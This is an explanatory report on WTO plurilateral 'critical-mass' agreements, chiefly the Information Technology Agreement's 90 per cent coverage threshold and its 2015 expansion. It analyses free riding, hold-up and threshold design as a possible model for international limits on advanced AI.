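# Critical-mass agreements in world trade and their use as a model for limits on AI

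## How the WTO makes rules, and what a plurilateral agreement is

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the body in which governments negotiate common rules for trade and settle disputes about them. Its 166 members account for 98 per cent of world trade, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Most WTO rules bind every member, but a plurilateral agreement, which some members conclude among themselves, binds only those that accept it.

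A few plurilateral agreements take effect only once the participating governments account for a stated share of the trade concerned, a condition called a coverage threshold. The best-known example comes from the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, in which governments with about 90 per cent of world trade in computers, semiconductors and related goods agreed to abolish their tariffs on those goods. Negotiators use "critical mass" to mean the level of participation at which governments are willing to be bound even though others stay out.

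Critical-mass agreements interest people who think about treaties to limit artificial intelligence because the capacity to build the most advanced systems is concentrated in a few states, so the signatories' share of that capacity matters more than their number. A government that would not restrain itself alone might also agree to do so on condition that its main rivals do the same.

### Decisions by consensus

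The WTO opened in 1995 under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, which governments signed at Marrakesh in April 1994. It inherited practices, including decision by consensus, from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that had governed trade in goods until then. Consensus means that no member present at the meeting formally objects, so a decision can pass even if some members stay silent or are absent. Any member at the meeting, whatever its size, can block a decision by objecting.

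The treaty allows members to vote if consensus fails. Each member has one vote, and an ordinary decision needs a simple majority, while authoritative interpretations and waivers need three quarters of the membership. In practice members do not use these rules. Adlung and Mamdouh (2017), in *Plurilateral Trade Agreements*, doubt that voting would help much, because the difficult decisions have been those that create new treaty obligations, which a sovereign state takes on only by consent. The amendment rules partly support this view. An amendment that alters members' rights and obligations normally takes effect once two thirds of the membership have accepted it, but only for the members that have accepted it.

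Before 1995, governments had more freedom to choose which trade rules to accept. The GATT had side agreements, known as codes, on matters such as subsidies and technical standards, and each code bound only the governments that joined it. Of the 128 GATT parties in 1995, 38 had joined the code on technical barriers to trade, 18 the one on subsidies and 13 the one on government procurement (Nakatomi, 2012, *Exploring Future Application of Plurilateral Trade Rules*). The negotiations that created the WTO turned most of the codes into rules for all members. Under this principle, called the single undertaking, a member accepts nearly the whole rulebook or none of it. That made the rules more predictable for traders, but it also gave every member a reason to block any new rule it did not want to follow. Interest in agreements among smaller groups grew as the next general round of negotiations,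 which opened at Doha in 2001, stalled.

### Equal treatment, schedules and bound tariffs

The rule of most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment largely determines what a group of members can do on its own. Article I of the GATT, reproduced in *GATT 1947 (Edited)*, requires any advantage that a government gives to a product of one country to go "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of all the others. If Canada lets in Japanese printers duty-free, it must do the same for Brazilian printers without asking Brazil for anything in return. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) contains a similar rule for services. Free trade areas are the main exception, but their members must remove barriers on substantially all the trade between them, so governments cannot use the exception for a deal about printers alone.

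Each member also has a schedule, its own list of binding market commitments, which all other members can enforce. For goods, the schedule is mostly a list of tariff rates. Under Article II of *The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade*, each listed rate is a ceiling on the ordinary customs duties the member may charge on other members' products. Trade lawyers call this ceiling the bound tariff, and they call the rate actually charged the applied tariff.

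Bound and applied tariffs can differ a good deal. Suppose a government has bound its tariff on printers at 10 per cent but charges 4. It can raise the tariff to 10 per cent at any time without breaking its commitment. If it charges 12, any member whose exporters are harmed can bring a case. A cut in the bound tariff is therefore a legal commitment, while the next minister can reverse a cut made only in the applied tariff.

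A schedule protects the products of all members, so a government that binds a tariff at zero does so for every member, including those that kept their own tariffs. This allows free riding, in which a country benefits from an agreement without taking on its obligations.

### Three legal routes for a group that wants to go further

Members that want to go further than the rest can write new commitments into their own schedules. They can also ask the whole membership to add their agreement to Annex 4, the part of the WTO Agreement that lists plurilateral agreements, or they can conclude a separate treaty.

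A government can add to its WTO commitments without other members' permission. Adlung and Mamdouh describe how the Information Technology Agreement took legal effect this way. Each participant added the new concessions to its tariff schedule and had the change certified, which is the WTO's procedure for recording it. There was no agreement for the other members to approve or block.

This route is more limited for goods than for services. A goods schedule deals essentially with tariffs and other border measures, so it has no natural place for promises about, say, how quickly a ministry approves foreign investments. The GATS allows "additional commitments" on any measure that affects trade in services, including licensing and technical standards, and members have used this to write regulatory rules into their schedules. One recent set of rules, on the domestic regulation of services, came out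 of a joint statement initiative, a negotiation that a group of WTO members opens without a mandate from the full membership. Critics dislike this method, and Third World Resurgence calls it a backdoor route around formal amendment of the GATS.

**Adding an agreement to Annex 4.** An agreement in Annex 4 creates rights and obligations only for the members that have accepted it. Its parties may therefore keep its benefits to themselves despite the MFN rule, while their committees work within the WTO's institutional framework. The parties also set their own terms for acceptance, entry into force, later accession and withdrawal. However, under Article X:9 of the WTO Agreement, the Ministerial Conference (the meeting of all members' ministers) may add an agreement to Annex 4 "exclusively by consensus", which rules out falling back on a vote.

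According to the Global Solutions Initiative, countries outside an agreement have a veto over it because an exclusive arrangement changes the existing balance of concessions for its participants only, and the whole membership struck that balance. Getting every member's consent has proved very hard. No new agreement has entered Annex 4 since the WTO began (Nakatomi 2025, *Utilization of Plurilateral Agreements and Their Limitations*). The two agreements there now, on civil aircraft and on government procurement, both descend from the old GATT codes.

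A proposal can fail at the WTO even when most members support it. A proposed agreement to make foreign investment easier has 131 participants, or 79 per cent of WTO members. Peter Ungphakorn, in Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), counts twelve attempts to add it to the WTO rulebook. All twelve failed, at least one because of India alone.

Members have made various proposals on the consensus rule, and South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) sorts them by effect and by the legal step each would need. Formal amendment looks close to hopeless. The general consensus rule is in Article IX and the one for Annex 4 is in Article X, and an amendment to either takes effect only when every member has accepted it, including any that value their veto.

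Governments can conclude a separate treaty among themselves on any subject that WTO rules do not cover. Where the treaty overlaps with those rules, the MFN obligation applies, and a party may have to give outsiders the benefits it meant only for its partners. Adlung and Mamdouh think the overlap is much larger in services than in goods because the GATS covers so much.

A separate treaty is not covered by the WTO's dispute procedure, and it can also fail to enter into force. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, led by the United States, Japan and the European Union (EU), was signed in 2011 but never took effect because the EU did not ratify it.

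The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which covers matters such as electronic signatures, contracts and invoices, took this route because its sponsors sought a place in Annex 4 and could not get consensus. In March 2026 they issued the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), which lets them go ahead in the meantime. An annex copies the WTO's dispute procedure into the agreement but replaces the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body with a committee of the parties. If the agreement enters the WTO rulebook, the annex lapses, except for some provisions for disputes then under way. The agreement is less separate from the WTO than the counterfeiting treaty was, since only WTO members may accept it and they deposit their acceptances with the WTO's Director-General.

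### Who is bound, who benefits, and what brings an agreement into force

Plurilateral agreements also differ in who gets the benefits. In an open plurilateral, the benefits go to all WTO members, including those that did not join. In a closed plurilateral, which Adlung and Mamdouh call "exclusive", the benefits go only to those that joined.

Whether a plurilateral is "open" in this sense depends on who receives its benefits, not on who may join. Any WTO member may accept the e-commerce agreement, but it is still closed because its parties affirm that it creates no rights for members that have not accepted it. Some of the literature uses "open plurilateral" more loosely, for an agreement that any country can join if it meets the conditions, so the same agreement may be described as open in one article and closed in another. "Closed" also describes only what an agreement's text provides. If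 one of its rules affects trade that the GATS already covers, the MFN obligation may still extend the benefit to WTO members outside the agreement.

You also can't always tell who benefits from an agreement by looking at whom it binds or where it appears in the WTO's rules. Commitments in a schedule benefit all members. But the Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft, which is in Annex 4 and binds only its signatories, also benefits non-signatories. Since January 1980 it has required signatories to abolish customs duties on the products it covers, whichever country they come from. The benefits reserved for signatories are mostly procedural, such as seats on the committee that oversees the agreement.

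Agreements also differ in what brings them into force. A coverage threshold requires participants to hold a stated share of an activity. A head-count threshold requires a stated number of acceptances, whatever the size of those accepting. The Trade Facilitation Agreement, a 2013 agreement on customs procedures meant for all WTO members, needed ratification by two thirds of them, so Chad's ratification counted as much as China's. The choice of threshold matters most when a large country stays out. If the agreement must cover 90 per cent of trade, a single government with 11 per cent can keep it from taking effect, whereas under a head-count threshold another country can take the absent one's place, provided enough countries are interested.

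The e-commerce agreement needs 45 acceptances to enter into force. Acceptance by the EU counts as 27, one for each member state. The members backing the agreement account for around 70 per cent of global trade, according to the *WTO E-Commerce Agreement (ECA)* page of Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, but it could enter into force with members that account for a far smaller share.

The term "critical mass" is used loosely, sometimes for a proportion of WTO members and sometimes for a proportion of trade. In a passage that Third World Network quotes, Australian officials told their parliament that joint statement initiatives "have been called 'critical mass' initiatives" and might become de facto trade rules if "a sufficient proportion of WTO Members" agreed to be bound. The Information Technology Agreement's condition concerned a proportion of trade instead.

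Open agreements usually have coverage thresholds because participants who must share the benefits with everyone want few important traders left outside. Members of a closed agreement can withhold the benefits from outsiders. No WTO rule requires this pairing, and a closed agreement could also have a coverage threshold, though the Government Procurement Agreement, under which governments open some of their public purchasing to one another's firms, has none. The e-commerce agreement had not entered into force by June 2026, when its sponsors were aiming for mid-2027, according to World Trade Scanner's *E-Commerce Agreement May Move to Plurilateral Frame Soon* (2026).

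| Agreement | Who is bound | Who benefits | What brings it into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Agreement | Participants, through their own schedules | All WTO members | Coverage threshold: participants with about 90 per cent of world trade in the products |
| Government Procurement Agreement | Members that accept it, under Annex 4 | Parties only | Its own terms of acceptance, with no coverage threshold |
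| Agreement on Electronic Commerce | Members that accept it, outside Annex 4 for now | Parties only | Head-count threshold: 45 acceptances |

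## The Information Technology Agreement and its 90 per cent condition

Fourteen governments signed the Information Technology Agreement on 13 December 1996, the last day of the WTO's first ministerial conference, in Singapore. That count treats the European Communities, as the EU was then called in the WTO, as one signatory. The WTO often gives the number as 29 because it counts the fifteen member states separately and adds Liechtenstein, for which Switzerland signed.

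The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) is two pages long. An annex sets out the procedure and is followed by lists of the products covered: computers, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors and the machines that make them, some scientific instruments, and software on discs or tape. The signatories agreed to abolish their tariffs on these goods by 2000 and to bind them at zero. They did not have to cut anything yet, because the annex made the cuts depend on how much of world trade in these goods the participants accounted for by April 1997.

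### Where the condition came from

American industry had already tried to get duty-free trade in electronics during the negotiations that created the WTO. The EU stayed out, partly because its chip makers objected, and the attempt failed. In 1995 American computer manufacturers proposed a separate agreement, and early the next year the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada began talks on one. *15 Years of the Information Technology Agreement* (2012), a history by WTO staff, describes negotiations that nearly failed more than once.

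Under the MFN rule, the four would have had to extend their zero tariffs to Asian exporting countries that kept their own tariffs. In *Information Technology Agreement (ITA)*, the WTO official Tang says this free riding was the reason for the 90 per cent condition.

According to the WTO history, the "critical mass" requirement of 1996 grew out of an 80 per cent rule in the US Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The act let the president cut tariffs by up to half in that decade's trade round, and by more for any category of goods in which the United States and the European Community together accounted for 80 per cent of world exports. Most of the benefit of an American cut in such a category would go to a partner that was also cutting its tariffs.

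The largest traders could also demand concessions in return for taking part. The EU made its support conditional on a role in the semiconductor arrangement that the United States and Japan were then renewing, and it got one. Some EU member states still wanted compensation for giving up their tariffs on chips, so the United States agreed to abolish duties on vodka, gin and other white spirits. The Asian exporters had less success. Several wanted consumer electronics on the list, but the four had decided early on to leave them out.

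### The test of April 1997

At Singapore the signatories accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in the products, according to the declaration. They gave themselves until 1 April 1997 to meet the 90 per cent condition. The annex was open to any WTO member and to any government in the process of joining it.

By 1 March 1997 each government that wanted to take part had to give all the others a document showing how it would write the zero tariffs into its schedule. The participants then reviewed these drafts and approved them by consensus, so any participant could hold up another's draft. The review let each government check, line by line, that its partners had listed everything they had promised. Duties would fall in four equal steps, in July 1997 and at the start of 1998, 1999 and 2000. In a specimen schedule that the WTO staff reproduce, a tariff of 6.9 per cent on wafers for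 electronics drops to 5.2, 3.5, 1.7 and finally zero.

Under paragraph 4 of the annex, participants would go ahead if governments "representing approximately 90 per cent of world trade" in the products had notified their acceptance by the meeting, and if all participants were satisfied with the timetable of cuts. A footnote assigned the calculation of this share to the WTO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, which was to use the most recent data available.

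The 90 per cent condition was flexible. If the total fell "somewhat short", participants could consider whether the countries with which they did most of their own trade in these goods had joined. At 87 per cent, for example, Norway could still have gone ahead if its main suppliers and customers had all joined, since the absent 13 per cent would hardly have affected it. The annex put no number on "somewhat short". It left the participants to establish at the meeting whether the criteria had been met, using a percentage supplied by the Secretariat.

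The annex also did not define "world trade". It does not say whether to count exports, imports or both, or whether sales between EU members count. These choices matter a good deal. Tang's tables, which include trade inside the EU, show the following shares for the products on the 1996 list.

| | Exports, 1996 (%) | Imports, 1996 (%) | Exports, 2011 (%) | Imports, 2011 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 31.0 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 24.4 |
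| United States | 19.8 | 22.4 | 9.5 | 14.6 |
| Japan | 14.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Singapore | 6.9 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Malaysia | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| China | 2.1 | 2.3 | 29.3 | 19.4 |
| India | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Under a 90 per cent threshold, a state with more than 10 per cent of trade is indispensable, because the others cannot meet the condition without it. In 1996 the EU and the United States were indispensable whether the Secretariat counted exports or imports, while Japan was indispensable only if the Secretariat counted exports. Leaving out trade between EU members lowers the EU's share of exports from 31 to about 14 per cent and raises the American share from 20 to about 25 per cent.

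By any of these counts, the fourteen signatories were a few percentage points short of the 90 per cent condition. On Tang's figures they had at most about 88 per cent of exports and 85 per cent of imports, so they needed some of the South-East Asian exporters to join, but not China, which then had about 2 per cent of the trade.

The trade statistics are rough. Customs codes often put a listed product in the same category as goods that are not on the list, and Tang's totals mostly leave out these mixed categories. He estimates that the omitted goods were worth less than $140 billion in 2010, when exports of the goods he could count were worth about $1,400 billion. The omission is up to a tenth of the trade he counted, and the threshold allowed a similar share to stay outside the agreement, so negotiators had good reason to write "approximately" 90 per cent.

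The participants did not need to use their discretion, because eleven more governments, including Malaysia, Thailand, India, Israel and Costa Rica, submitted schedules that passed the review. When the participants met on 26 March 1997, they had 25 approved schedules, which covered 40 participants counting each EU state and Liechtenstein separately. The Secretariat estimated that they accounted for more than 92 per cent of world trade in information technology products, and they decided to go ahead.

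During the consensus review, the United States entered a reservation against the EU's schedule because of a dispute over EU tariffs on network equipment and on computers with multimedia functions. Without that schedule, the total would have been far below 90 per cent. The United States withdrew the reservation, saying it did not want to delay the agreement. Panama and Poland had submitted their documents after 1 March. According to the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997), participants agreed to meet again in mid-April and treat those documents, once approved, as if they had been approved with the others.

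Membership then grew without any further threshold. By early 2016 the agreement had 82 participants, which accounted for 97 per cent of trade in the sector, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016). Tang attributes the growth mainly to three causes. China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and others took on the commitments while negotiating their entry to the WTO, several Latin American countries did so in free trade talks with the United States, and others came in by joining the EU. In most of these cases the existing participants had something else to offer or withhold, so the growth does not show that 53 governments changed their minds about tariffs on computers.

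### How the promises became binding on each government

Meeting the threshold allowed the agreement to start, but it did not change any government's tariff commitments. Each participant still had to amend its own schedule, under a procedure that the GATT parties adopted in 1980. The government sends its revised schedule to all WTO members, which have three months to object. If none does, the Director-General certifies the change. Six participants, including the EU and India, sent in their schedules on 2 April 1997. Others first had to get approval at home, and the Director-General did not certify the last schedules until 1998.

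From then on the zero tariffs were ordinary WTO commitments, which even a member outside the agreement, such as Brazil, could enforce. WTO staff point out that the declaration itself is not among the treaties whose breach a member can take to WTO dispute settlement. Complainants therefore rely on the schedule and on Article II of the GATT.

The 90 per cent test applied only once. The 1996 text has no clause under which the tariff cuts lapse if coverage later falls. A participant that wants to reverse its cuts has to renegotiate its schedule under the GATT's general rules and offer compensation to the trading partners most affected, regardless of how many other participants have kept their commitments.

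India's tariff disputes illustrate the distinction between the agreement and the schedule. From 2014, India introduced duties of up to 20 per cent on mobile phones, network equipment and other electronic goods. The EU, Japan and Taiwan (a WTO member under the name Chinese Taipei) each brought a case, and WTO panels reported on all three in April 2023.

India based its defence on the Information Technology Agreement. It argued that it had promised free trade in the products that existed in 1996, and that smartphones and much of the other equipment came later. Its schedule now appeared to include them, India said, because it had enlarged its commitments by mistake when it moved them from the old customs codes to the revised ones. It added that the law of treaties lets a state escape a commitment that rests on such an error.

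The panels rejected both arguments. They held that India's obligations came from the wording of its schedule, and that the Information Technology Agreement could not narrow them, even though it had prompted India to make those commitments. They also held that India had not met the conditions for pleading error. The panels found that, on most of the disputed goods, India was charging duties above its bound rate of zero.

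The legal ruling was clear but has had little practical effect. India appealed against the report in Japan's case in May 2023 and against the one in the EU's case that December. A panel report does not become binding while it is under appeal, and the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. In the third case, India and Taiwan repeatedly asked the WTO to put off adopting the report while they looked for a settlement. A government that breaches its schedule can therefore delay the consequences for years.

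### How the product lists aged

The negotiators in 1996 knew that their lists would become outdated, and they described the goods in two ways. Attachment A identifies most products by their numbers in the Harmonized System, the international system customs officers use to classify goods. Attachment B describes certain products in words and makes them duty-free "wherever they are classified". It covers goods whose classification was already in dispute, such as flat-panel displays and set-top boxes that connect a television to the internet.

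Much of the difficulty came from machines that do several jobs. A computer with speakers and a television tuner could count as a computer, on which the EU had agreed to abolish its duty, or as a television, which it wanted to protect. Together, the participants' schedules list sixteen different customs codes even for plain "computers", including one for motorcycles, presumably because of a typing error.

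This problem led to the first major case about the agreement's products. The EU charged duty on three kinds of goods, and the United States, Japan and Taiwan complained that all three were on the duty-free list. A panel ruled largely in their favour in August 2010.

The EU had charged duty on some flat-panel displays because they had a digital connector and could show pictures from devices other than a computer. The panel found that some of these displays fell within the wording of the EU's commitment on flat panels, or within its duty-free line for computer input and output units. On one of the claims, it made an exception for certain displays on which the EU had suspended its duty. The EU had also classified set-top boxes with a hard disk as recording equipment, but the panel held that a box that can record may still be a set-top box. The third group was office machines that print, scan,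 copy and fax, which the EU had classified as photocopiers. The panel found that they could not belong under that heading because they do not copy by the photocopying process.

Neither side appealed, and the WTO adopted the report a month later. A product can therefore gain functions after 1996 and keep its duty-free status if it still fits the wording of the schedule. India lost a case thirteen years later on much the same reasoning. When a product does not fit the existing wording, litigation does not help, and governments have to agree on a new list.

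Under the 1996 annex, participants were to meet periodically and decide "by consensus" whether to add products in the light of new technology. They started almost at once, and by February 1998 they had fourteen lists of proposed products, ranging from optical fibres and loudspeakers to radar and spacecraft. The EU and the United States disagreed about photocopiers. Malaysia wanted consumer electronics, which the EU and India opposed, and India objected to goods with radar and navigation functions. In November the chairman put forward a smaller package, which 35 of the 44 participants were ready to accept. India and Malaysia were not ready to accept it, El Salvador and the Philippines wanted more time, and the other five gave no reason. Because additions required consensus, the 35 could not add any products, even though all 44 participants had joined voluntarily.

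Smaller changes to the agreement also stalled. In 2011 the chairman of its committee proposed that participants endorse common customs codes for 18 of the products that the agreement describes in words. Experts had already narrowed the options to one code for each product. By then a revision of the Harmonized System had changed 16 of those codes, and a year later the committee had still not decided.

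### The expansion of 2012 to 2015

Several governments proposed a larger list of products in May 2012. Negotiators settled the text in July 2015 and concluded the deal in Nairobi that December. It covers 201 further products, including touch screens, satellite navigation equipment and a newer generation of integrated circuits, according to the WTO's *The Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2015). It also covers loudspeakers, headphones and video cameras, so Malaysia got some of the consumer goods it had asked for in 1998. The participants valued annual exports of the 201 products at about $1.3 trillion, or a tenth of world trade.

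That sum excludes trade within the EU and re-exports through Hong Kong, according to a footnote to the WTO's *Ministerial Statement on the Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2015). The statement lists 24 participants, counting the EU as one. The European Commission counts 53 by adding Liechtenstein and the EU's 28 member states at the time.

India, Indonesia and Turkey stayed out of the 2015 expansion of the agreement, although Indonesia and Turkey had signed the original declaration in Singapore. Exporters in all three countries still benefited from the tariff cuts.

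India had helped to block the 1998 package, but it could not block the expansion because the participants wrote a separate declaration, with its own lists and parties, instead of amending the 1996 agreement. Winslett (2017), in *Critical Mass Agreements*, calls the result the most successful attempt at liberalising trade under the WTO since 1995 and recommends it as a template. The contrast with 1998 partly supports him, since much the same governments failed under a consensus rule and succeeded without one. But the old lists had also grown steadily less useful to their industries in the seventeen years between the attempts, and two attempts are too few to show how much of the success was due to the procedure.

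The new declaration also had a 90 per cent condition. Under paragraph 7, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016), each party would implement its cuts once the parties had approved draft schedules that "represent approximately 90 per cent of world trade" in the products. The Secretariat again did the calculation. In 1997 the participants had counted governments that had notified their acceptance, whereas the new test was based on approved schedules. The new declaration also left out the earlier sentence about falling "somewhat short". Ministers recorded in Nairobi that the approved schedules covered about 90 per cent, so they only just met the condition.

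By this time China could not be left out. Its share of exports in the table above, which covers only the older products, rose from 2 per cent in 1996 to 29 per cent in 2011. China used its position to get more time to phase out its tariffs. ITIF (2016), an American think tank that favours free trade in technology, complained that China had pushed late in the talks for phase-outs of five to seven years on more than half its products, when the standard was three. According to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, the final deal gave China up to seven years on roughly 40 per cent of the items. The other participants did not approve China's schedule until the day they closed the deal in Nairobi.

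China also proposed a trigger that would suspend the deal if membership later fell below critical mass. ITIF found China's approach to the expansion hard to understand in a country that had gained so much from the first agreement, but the worry about coverage is easier to follow. Participants cannot readily leave, since their tariffs are bound, but their joint share of trade can still fall if trade moves to countries outside the agreement. Vietnam's exports of the original products grew from almost nothing in 1996 to $8.9 billion in 2011, and Vietnam was not a party to the expansion. Because coverage was only about 90 per cent from the start, it would not take much growth of that kind to bring it below the threshold, and China would still have to give everyone zero tariffs.

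A trigger would have met that concern but made future tariffs less certain for exporters. A company deciding where to build a factory values a bound tariff because it will still apply in ten years. Under China's proposal, the tariff would have depended on other countries' trade, measured by imperfect statistics, and a modest shift in production could have brought the duties back everywhere at once.

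The other participants offered China a promise of talks instead. Inside Trade's *Countries Reach ITA Expansion Deal After Compromise On 'Critical Mass'* (2015) describes the compromise as non-binding language under which members would hold discussions if the participants ceased to represent a critical mass. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on the Expansion of Trade in Information Technology Products* (2015) says that "an appropriate opportunity shall be found to discuss the issue in the future". Tariffs would change after such a discussion only if governments agreed to change them. China, which perhaps had the most to lose from free riding, settled for a test at the start and a promise to talk later.

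The parties also promised to review the new list by January 2018 and then before each regular revision of the customs codes. Industry groups, mostly American, have campaigned since about 2021 for a third round, known as ITA-3, to add newer products. Participation in the original agreement has levelled off. In December 2020 the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page gave 82 participants and about 97 per cent of world trade in the products, the same figures the European Commission had given in 2016. New members can therefore add very little to the coverage of the 1996 list. The remaining gaps are products not yet covered and large economies that have not accepted the 2015 list.

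## Free riding and how high a threshold should be

The Information Technology Agreement took effect once its participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in the products it covered. The American law behind this condition had set the threshold at 80 per cent. A higher threshold leaves less trade outside an agreement, but it also lets more governments block the agreement by refusing to join.

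Because the MFN rule extends a tariff cut to every WTO member, a country has a reason to stay out of the talks if its exporters will benefit anyway. Countries that do negotiate have a reason to offer less, since part of the benefit they negotiate will go to their competitors. The economist Jacob Viner described a related reaction in 1924, writing that countries "deliberately refrain from making concessions" so that they need not extend them to others (quoted in Ludema and Mayda, 2010, *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?*).

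### An example with ten equal markets

In a simple example, ten countries have markets of equal size. When one of them opens its market, each of the other nine gains 1 unit a year from selling there. Opening costs the country 6 units a year in lost tariff revenue and damage to the industries it had protected. Under MFN treatment, the country has to open to all nine or to none.

If k countries have opened, each gains k − 1 from the others' markets and loses 6 by opening its own, so it nets k − 7. A closed country gains k and loses nothing. If all ten open, each nets 3. But no government will open on its own, because it would lose 6 and would not change what the other nine do. Even if the other nine were already open, the tenth would get 9 by staying closed and only 3 by joining them. So all ten markets stay closed, and no country gains anything.

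A threshold can give a government a reason to join. Suppose the ten draw up an agreement that takes effect once eight governments accept it, and seven have done so. If the eighth refuses, no markets open and it gets 0. If it accepts, seven other markets open to it and it nets 7 − 6 = 1. A ninth government would net 2 by joining but gets 8 by staying out, so it stays out. The agreement therefore starts with eight participants that net 1 each and two free riders that get 8 each.

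| Threshold (countries) | Each participant nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 3 | (no outsiders) | 30 |

Eight is the lowest threshold at which participants gain. At seven they only break even, and below seven they lose. But every government would rather be one of the two outsiders, so each has a reason to wait and hope that eight others accept, and the agreement fails if three of them wait too long.

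With a threshold of ten, no government can free ride. Each government nets 3 if it accepts and gets 0 if it refuses, and the total is as high as it can be. But each government also has a veto. If opening would cost one of them 10 instead of 6, because its protected industry is unusually large, it would lose 1 by joining. It would therefore refuse, and the other nine would get nothing. With a threshold of nine, they could go ahead without it and net 2 each.

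A government may also use its veto to bargain. Under a threshold of ten, the last government to accept can ask for a share of the 27 units that the other nine stand to gain, perhaps as a longer phase-out or a concession on another subject. Economists call this hold-up. With a threshold of eight, the others could refuse an excessive demand and turn to one of the two governments still outside, which would prefer a net gain of 1 to no agreement.

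The threshold only gets the agreement started. Once eight markets are open, a participant could close its own and still sell in the other seven, which would raise its yearly gain from 1 to 7. The agreement also needs something to hold participants to their promises, as bound tariffs do in the WTO.

### Which states can block an agreement

Real markets differ in size, so each state's share matters. Suppose an agreement needs participants that together account for at least a share T of world trade, and one state has a share s. The others together have 1 − s, so they can reach the threshold without that state only if 1 − s is at least T. Any state with a share above 1 − T is therefore indispensable. Likewise, a group of smaller states can block the agreement by staying out together if their shares add up to more than 1 − T.

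At a threshold of 90 per cent, there can be as many as nine indispensable states. At 80 per cent there can be at most four, since each needs more than 20 per cent of trade, and at two-thirds there can be at most two. The earlier table gives 2011 figures for seven traders in the products on the 1996 list. Of these, a 90 per cent test based on imports would have made the EU, China and the United States indispensable. An 80 per cent test would have made only the EU indispensable, or only China if the test had used exports. At two-thirds, none of the seven would have been indispensable.

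The quantity 1 − T is also the largest share of trade that can be outside the agreement when it starts. Negotiators therefore face a trade-off between free riding and hold-up. Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent halves the trade that can free ride, from 20 per cent to 10, but also halves the share a single state needs to block the agreement. China had this kind of leverage in the 2015 expansion, when it obtained phase-outs of up to seven years.

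The severity of the trade-off depends on how trade is distributed among states. Suppose two states have 40 per cent each and twenty others have 1 per cent each. Both large states are indispensable at any threshold above 60 per cent. Raising the threshold from 65 to 95 per cent then prevents most free riding without giving any single small state a veto, although six of them could block the agreement together. If ten states have 10 per cent each, the same change gives all ten a veto.

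### The customary 80 per cent

Negotiators have used a rule of thumb for the threshold, which Adlung and Mamdouh put at "some 80 or 90%" of the world market concerned. They consider this a high bar and think it helps explain why a growing number of trade experts prefer closed agreements.

The 80 per cent figure rests on custom. Chochua and Iodice (2026) write in *Tariff Cuts, Policy Uncertainty, and the Force of Many*, a working paper on the 2015 expansion, that legal writers often cite it "without an economic foundation". The example above suggests that no single number could be right for every subject, since the group needs eight countries before joining is worthwhile at a cost of 6, but only four at a cost of 2.

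Hoekman and Sabel (2020) argue in *Plurilateral Cooperation in a Multilateral Trade Order* that critical-mass agreements are feasible only if the participants capture most of the benefits of opening their markets. Their share of world trade is a convenient stand-in for their share of the benefits, since countries that do most of the trade in a product will usually get most of the gain from freeing it.

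Free riding hardly matters for some subjects. Hoekman and Sabel cite good regulatory practice, such as making rules transparent or asking firms to comment on a draft. A government benefits from these practices whether or not other governments adopt them, so it loses nothing by extending the advantages to everyone. Free riding is also difficult when cooperation needs action on both sides. If two countries agree to accept each other's safety tests, a third country gets no benefit until somebody accepts its tests too. For subjects like these, Hoekman and Sabel recommend open plurilateral agreements, in the looser sense of agreements that any qualifying country can join.

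### Does opening a market really cost anything?

Tariff cuts may be closer to good regulatory practice than the ten-country example suggests. A tariff raises prices for a country's own consumers and for firms that use imported parts, so a country often benefits from abolishing its own tariffs. If each country in the example gained overall from opening its market, each would do so even if the others did not, and a government that kept its market closed would mostly be harming its own country.

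Information technology fits this objection well. Lee-Makiyama (2011), in *Future-proofing world trade in technology*, points out that electronics companies buy components and specialised skills worldwide, so tariffs reduce their margins more than they protect them from competitors. About a third of the trade was in components. A country that taxes imported chips makes it more expensive to build computers at home. Even so, Lee-Makiyama regards free riding as a real risk in an open agreement. In 2011, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and South Africa had still not joined.

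Governments may nevertheless see a tariff cut as a loss. A protected industry knows what it stands to lose and can lobby, while the savings are spread across many consumers. A large importer also has an economic reason to keep a tariff. When it taxes a product, it buys less, and if its market is big enough, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of the business, in effect paying part of the tariff. Economists call this an improvement in the importer's terms of trade, the prices it gets for its exports relative to the prices it pays for its imports.

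A small country cannot move world prices this way, so it has less to lose by cutting tariffs. The objection is therefore strongest for small countries and weakest for the largest importers, which a coverage threshold is mainly meant to bring in. Free riding by small countries does the participants little harm, because they send few of their exports to those countries.

### What tariff records show about free riding

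In a series of papers, Ludema and Mayda study free riding among exporters that bargain with a single importer over its tariff on one product. In their model, each exporting country decides whether to take part. Those that do compensate the importer for cutting its tariff, while those that stay out get the lower tariff without giving anything in return.

In the model, leaving aside domestic politics and free trade agreements, the negotiated tariff is roughly the tariff the importer would have chosen alone, multiplied by the share of its imports that comes from exporters outside the talks. If an importer would have charged 20 per cent, the tariff falls to about 5 per cent when exporters supplying three quarters of its imports take part, and to zero when all of them do. The effect of free riding therefore grows steadily with the outsiders' share, with no jump when the participants' share reaches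 80 or 90 per cent.

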